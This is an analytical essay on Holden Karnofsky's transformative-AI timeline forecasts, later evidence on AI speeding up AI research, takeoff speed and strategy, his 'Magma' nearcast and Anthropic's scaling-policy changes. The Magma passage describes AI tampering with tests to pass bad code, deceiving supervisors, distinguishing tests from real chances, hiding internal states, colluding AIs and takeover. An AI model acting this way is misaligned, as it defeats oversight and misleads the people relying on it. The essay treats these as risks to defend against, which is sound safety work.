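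He also tested the staff polls against the question of how many researchers a lab would give up to keep its best models. By his calculation, if AI made each researcher seven times faster, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers about such a trade, the median answer was 40% of headcount. Tadepalli calculated that this implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times for the researchers and only 1.10–1.12 times for overall progress, though he expected the true effect to be somewhat higher. Answers to either question are weak evidence, but the question about the trade at least makes people consider what they would give up.

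Tadepalli also expected a smaller effect because of Google DeepMind's progress. By his reading, its results on automating research look closer to OpenAI's than to METR's picture of Anthropic, yet its public models went from far behind those of both rivals to roughly level with them within six months. If AI's help with research decided which lab led, DeepMind should have struggled to catch up. He accepted that its unreleased models are probably still behind.

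AI seems to perform better on benchmarks than in work inside AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. Estimates based on METR's measure were 33 times what OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times what Google found.

All of this evidence concerns AI research. It shows that Karnofsky's feedback loop has probably started in that one industry, though its strength could be anything from slight to very large. AI research is also an unusually favourable case, because much of it is code that a computer can run and score within hours, while a biologist may have to wait weeks for cells to grow.

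### From AI research to all of science

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, expects AI to progress quickly from doing AI research to doing everything else. After METR's study, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. At that point, a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028.

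Only the second forecast is about anything like PASTA. The AI it describes could do the thinking in every science, although experiments would still need robots or people. In 2021, Karnofsky struggled to see how anyone could put the probability of transformative AI by 2036 above 50%. The second forecast's range goes up to 65% for a similar milestone by 2028.

Tadepalli's most important objection applies here. METR studied how far AI is automating AI research. People who expect superintelligence to take much longer usually accept that AI research could be automated soon, but they doubt that AI could then master other fields without slowly collecting data from them. METR's study doesn't address that doubt. Readers who were confident in 2025 that AI research would resist automation should now be much less confident, but those who thought the rest of science was the hard part have little reason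 to change their forecasts.

The forecasts have also been unstable. *AI 2027* showed AI automating all coding in early 2027. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, had moved his median for that milestone to late 2029 by the end of 2025, then back to mid-2028 by April 2026. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that the group's dates hardly changed in August. Three months later, the group moved them sharply earlier because of a study of a single company.

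### Judging a forecast before its dates arrive

Nobody can yet say that Karnofsky's forecast was wrong, since it allows both for transformative AI in 2028 and for none before 2100. Even its first deadline, 2036, will settle little by itself. Suppose one person had given transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by then and another had given it 50%. If it arrives, the result favours the second person's forecast by five to one, but if it doesn't, the result favours the first person's by only 1.8 to one (90% against 50%).

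In the meantime, a forecast can still fail if its probabilities contradict one another, as the researchers' answers did in the 2017 survey, or if its intermediate predictions turn out wrong. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their scenario's intermediate predictions and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they had predicted. They later revised that figure to about 75%. Their group's statistical model then failed in the opposite direction. Even its most aggressive version had given less than a 4% chance to the speed-up they inferred from METR's study. Such an unlikely result doesn't prove the model wrong, but they sensibly looked for mistakes in it.

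Repeated revisions in one direction are another warning sign, because a forecaster who uses all the evidence shouldn't be able to guess which way the next revision will go. Cotra has twice revised her forecasts toward faster progress, as other forecasters often have. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with AI progress over the previous 18 months. He found that superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

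By this standard, the most doubtful part of Karnofsky's 2021 forecast is the 50% ceiling he suggested for 2036. His "more than 10%" is much harder to fault, but partly because it is so vague. It would be accurate whether he believed the probability was 11% or 45%, and someone planning for the next ten years might act quite differently on each.

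## How expected dates shaped priorities and plans

Karnofsky's dates did more to get readers' attention than to guide their actions. His case for urgency depends on transformative AI arriving while people alive today can still influence it, but the advice at the end of the series would be much the same whether it arrived in 2036 or 2060.

Karnofsky wanted a good estimate of the date more than of any other number, and he granted in Cold Takes that the view that the major changes are centuries away lacks "the same urgency for our generation". Someone who expects PASTA in 500 years can accept nearly all of the series' other claims and still work on something else.

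The stakes, though, come from what happens after AI arrives, while the date mostly determines who can act and how long they have to prepare. PASTA's early arrival in 2030 would hardly matter if it changed the world no more than spreadsheets did. If it instead arrived in 2090 and set off explosive growth, the long-run future would be just as much at stake, but fewer of Karnofsky's readers would be around to help.

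In his practical advice, Karnofsky listed the arrival date of transformative AI as one of several open questions, along with takeoff speed and whether governments or private companies should lead AI development. He gave much more space to how hard it will be to stop AI from becoming misaligned.

### Caution and competition

Karnofsky described two ways of thinking about what would help. In the "caution" frame, the worst outcomes come from building PASTA too quickly or carelessly. He ranked four ways the transition could go, from worst to best:

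1. Misaligned AI takes control and pursues its own objectives, pushing humans aside or killing them.
2. People keep control of their AI, but rival countries or groups race to copy their AIs and expand before anyone else does. They might go to war, or one ruler might end up permanently in charge of much of the galaxy.
3. Countries negotiate limits in advance. For example, each might agree to create only a certain number of digital people and keep them to one region of space.
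4. The world delays every irreversible step until people have had a long time to work out together what they want, which the philosopher Toby Ord calls the "Long Reflection".

In the "competition" frame, who gets PASTA first matters most, because that government or company may make the crucial decisions about everything that follows. Someone who thinks this way might try to speed up AI development in less authoritarian countries, or help a company with wise leaders get ahead. Someone in the "caution" frame could see both actions as harmful because they add to the rush. The two frames can also support the same plan. For example, a careful developer might hurry now to build a lead, then use that lead to work on safety.

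Karnofsky took both the competition and caution frames seriously, but worried that people would overrate competition because they enjoy helping the good side win and tend to be too confident about which side is good. Speeding up a favoured company can also be exciting and profitable, while caution is rarely exciting or profitable.

How much weight each frame deserves depends heavily on how hard alignment is. If it is easy, whoever builds advanced AI first will probably be able to use it as they wish, so who that is matters a lot. If it is very hard, a race could be disastrous whoever wins. Karnofsky cited an informal survey sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. Some respondents saw less than a 5% chance that alignment problems would drastically reduce the value of the future, and others saw more than a 95% chance. Given this disagreement, he declined to say which frame deserved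 more weight.

Karnofsky instead recommended a few things that looked good in either frame: technical research on alignment, research on the open strategic questions, making governments and societies "nicer", and building a community of people who take the problem seriously. He didn't think money was the main shortage. In his view, even $1 trillion sent to the right place wouldn't solve the problem, because too few people understood it well enough to know what to do.

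None of these recommendations depends on a particular date, but some take much longer than others to produce results. An alignment researcher might produce something useful within a year or two, whereas making a country's government more thoughtful and inclusive could take a generation. A reader who expects PASTA within five years should therefore put much more weight on alignment research than a reader who expects it in 2060.

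The series closes with "Call to Vigilance", in which Karnofsky asked readers not to rush to "do something" and then move on. He suggested that they learn about AI and relevant policy areas, look for chances to move into more relevant careers, and meet others with the same concerns. He also linked to a form where they could leave their details in case someone later needed their skills.

This was sensible advice for someone who thought transformative AI had a bit more than a 10% chance of arriving within 15 years. It would be riskier if the shortest current forecasts are right, because someone who spends three years getting into position might be too late. The advice can still hold, since vigilance includes acting when the time comes, which may already have happened.

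### Whether speed matters more than the date

Some people who work on AI risk think takeoff speed is a better guide to strategy than the date when advanced AI arrives, because speed determines how much warning people get and how many mistakes they can correct.

Suppose a safety project helps only if it finishes before transformative AI arrives. Under the 2021 odds, a project that finishes in 2036 has just under a 90% chance of being in time, and one that finishes in 2060 has about a 50% chance.

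Now suppose the results can still help during the transition, and the probability of arrival is spread evenly between the forecast's dates. A six-month transition raises the later project's chance of being in time only to about 51%. A ten-year transition raises it to about 67%, because the project is then in time if transformative AI arrives after 2050. Slowing the transition therefore helps, but less than finishing the research 24 years earlier.

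This calculation treats safety as a task that people finish once. If they have to keep correcting their safeguards, the speed of the transition matters much more. If it takes a year to notice that a safeguard has failed, repair it and test the repair, a ten-year transition leaves time for ten corrections and a six-month transition for none.

Takeoff speed also affects which research is worth doing beforehand. In a slow takeoff, AI becomes a large part of the economy before it is very dangerous, and it has many of the faults that would make later systems dangerous. Companies then have commercial reasons to work on those faults, so people worried about catastrophe can concentrate on whatever the companies are likely to neglect. In a fast takeoff, the danger may never look much more obvious than it does now, and people who worried in advance have to do most of the work themselves. Two researchers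 who expect transformative AI in the same year could reasonably choose different projects because they disagree about takeoff speed.

The main objection is that a slow takeoff might not give much useful warning. Developers fix the faults they can see, and if they train AI on human approval, they may also teach it to hide the rest. Years of apparently good behaviour could then make people less careful. Some research and persuasion also takes years, no matter how many people work on it. If the transition takes five years and the necessary research takes six, the research will finish too late. These are good reasons to start early even if takeoff will be slow, but they don't make a fast takeoff safer.

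*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* defends an argument it attributes to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, that people should accept an earlier takeoff in exchange for a slower one. On this view, a year during takeoff is worth more than a year before it because researchers can study the powerful systems themselves instead of guessing what they will be like.

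The exchange works only if an earlier start makes takeoff slower. One reason to think it does is that more computer chips would already be available if the breakthrough came later. But a later breakthrough would also suggest that AI progress is harder than it looked and is likely to remain hard.

The research institute Forethought takes the second view. Its note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (also published as *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage?*) compares how much good a person's work would do if AI fully automates AI research by 2027, 2035 or 2045, leaving aside how likely each scenario is. Forethought predicts a slower takeoff in the later scenarios.

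Its two authors, Mia and Will, estimated how good the future would be in each scenario if humans avoided an AI takeover. They multiplied their probabilities of avoiding several other failures, including extreme concentration of power and catastrophic war. They estimated that the 2035 future would be 30–50% more valuable than the 2027 one and 55–90% more valuable than the 2045 one, though the 90% seems to be an arithmetic slip, since Mia's own probabilities imply about 75%. In their estimates, 2027 does worse mainly because a small group in the United States might seize power, and 2045 does worse mainly because China has more influence.

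They estimated that someone who could reduce the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario should focus on the 2027 scenario only if they could reduce the risk there by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points. They thought experienced researchers and policymakers might well meet this threshold, because they can start immediately and already have ties to the leading companies. Funders probably can't, because new organisations need years before they can spend large sums well. They tentatively suggested that people trying to improve the future in other ways focus on 2045.

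The authors called some of their probabilities "illegible guesses", and the exact thresholds don't deserve much trust. But their approach has a clear advantage over asking whether dates or speed matter more in general, because a philanthropist and an alignment researcher can agree on every forecast and still have good reasons to prepare for different decades.

### Planning for AI within a year

In 2022 Karnofsky tried another way of dealing with uncertain dates, which he called *nearcasting*. He assumed that transformative AI would arrive very soon, in a world much like today's, and asked what people should do. He explained on Cold Takes that the nearest case is the easiest to picture, and that readers can then ask how the answer would change in other cases. Karnofsky thought arrival within ten years was possible, which made the exercise more urgent, but he assumed "very soon" for planning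 and had not changed his forecast to match.

In *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, Karnofsky (2022) imagined a leading AI company, Magma, that has good reason to think it can build transformative AI within a year. Magma has six months to two years to prepare safety measures before another developer is likely to deploy something similar.

Magma uses a method that Cotra called *human feedback on diverse tasks*. An AI attempts many kinds of work, and people reward results that look good, with help from automated tests. For instance, someone might ask the AI to write a computer program and reward it if the program passes its tests. But the AI might tamper with the tests so that bad code appears to work. If nobody notices, the AI learns from the reward to deceive its supervisors. If people punish only the deceptions they catch, the AI could learn to wait until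 it can't be caught.

Karnofsky assumed, for the sake of the exercise, that this method would by default produce AI that tries to overpower humanity. If Magma deploys its AI, it might then cause a catastrophe itself, but if it holds back, a less careful company might cause one. It therefore tries to make AI safe enough to help with the wider problem, for example by finding security holes before hostile AI can use them, doing alignment research, or helping governments monitor one another's AI projects.

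Ideally, Magma's AI would want what people would want if they fully understood the situation. Since nobody knows how to train for that directly, Magma also aims for narrower properties. Its AI should answer straightforward questions honestly, let people change it or shut it down, and explain its work. If someone asks for a better solar panel, the AI should teach engineers the principles behind the design instead of giving them a list of instructions that happens to work.

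Karnofsky went through many possible measures, and each could fail.

| Measure | What Magma would do | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| More accurate rewards | Split work into pieces small enough to judge, or have two AIs argue opposite sides | The AI behaves well in training but differently in new situations |
| Adversarial training | Search for situations that tempt the AI to misbehave, and penalise it when it does | The AI learns to tell tests from real opportunities |
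| Reading internal states | Examine the AI's inner workings for signs of deception | Training on the results teaches the AI to disguise its inner workings |
| Limited AI | Use narrow or short-sighted systems that have less reason to deceive | The systems are too weak to do what Magma needs |
| Checks and balances | Use different AIs to look for faults in one another | The AIs collude, or people can't tell which one is right |

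Magma would also need strong computer security, and staff whom an AI couldn't easily manipulate.

The separate purpose of testing is to find out whether these measures are working. Magma might take code that has passed its normal checks and spend 100 times the usual effort looking for hidden problems. It might also examine an AI's internal states only during tests and never use the results in training, so that the AI has less reason to learn to disguise them.

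One of Karnofsky's tests gives the AI an incentive to misbehave. Magma puts an AI that is too weak to threaten the world into a virtual environment, where it could either help other AIs as expected or seize control. Magma promises to spend $10 million running the environment whatever the AI does, and not to punish it for taking over. An AI that wants control then has a good reason to take it now, which would warn Magma. It might still behave well in the hope that some future AI would reward it, but it couldn't count on that.

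Karnofsky thought that if a test found serious deception, Magma should treat it as evidence that its methods were failing, look for better ones and warn other developers, rather than simply train the behaviour away and carry on. Strong evidence of this kind could also support a case for slowing AI development everywhere.

Karnofsky didn't sympathise with anyone who put the chance of an AI takeover in this scenario below 10% or above 90%. This range applies only if the scenario's assumptions hold, so it isn't an estimate of the overall risk from AI. He considered the danger serious but not inevitable, and thought taking it more seriously would probably reduce it. In a later nearcast, *Success without dignity*, he still found it plausible that aligning roughly human-level AI would be trivial, or that it would be "fiendishly hard".

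Even with the date fixed, much of Karnofsky's answer depended on how quickly AI improved. If each generation of AI is only slightly more capable than the last, Magma can use systems it already trusts to supervise the next ones. If AI suddenly becomes far more capable than its supervisors, he expected nearly all the measures to fail. He suspected that many of the people most confident of disaster were picturing such a jump. An early date also causes problems, because some measures, such as building a secure operating system, take a long time even with AI's help.

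One published reply argued that many of the measures would probably not work and that Magma should rely more on cooperation. It pointed out that Karnofsky himself had called the competition frame overrated. In its alternative plan, Magma would help other careful companies align their AI, and the leading companies would agree in advance to deploy whichever system was best aligned. Magma might then have to hold back a fairly safe system because a rival's was safer.

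This would remove part of the reason to race, and it fits Karnofsky's ranking of outcomes better than a plan centred on one company. But rivals would need a way to compare how well aligned their systems were, which Magma finds hard to measure. With less than two years to negotiate, the rivals would probably need to begin before anyone knew who was ahead.

### The pause commitment

Karnofsky later helped develop and promote *if-then commitments*, under which a developer whose model gains a dangerous ability must have certain safeguards ready or delay the model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. Karnofsky led the development of version 3, which in February 2026 dropped the implied promise to pause, as Williams and Freund explained in *Anthropic's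 RSP v3.0*.

Short timelines were part of the reason. Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable chance of reaching the higher thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky thought the company couldn't have the required security ready by then without something close to a long pause. Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, less responsible developers would take the lead. Anthropic (2026) also admitted that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold.

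Critics found this inconsistent with Karnofsky's earlier support for conditional pauses. He replied that he had always expected such commitments to work mainly through regulation and had written about escape clauses. His reply is a reasonable defence of his own writing but a weaker defence of Anthropic, which Williams and Freund faulted for letting people think its promise was binding.

Seven months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for AI to improve more slowly so that work on its risks could keep up.
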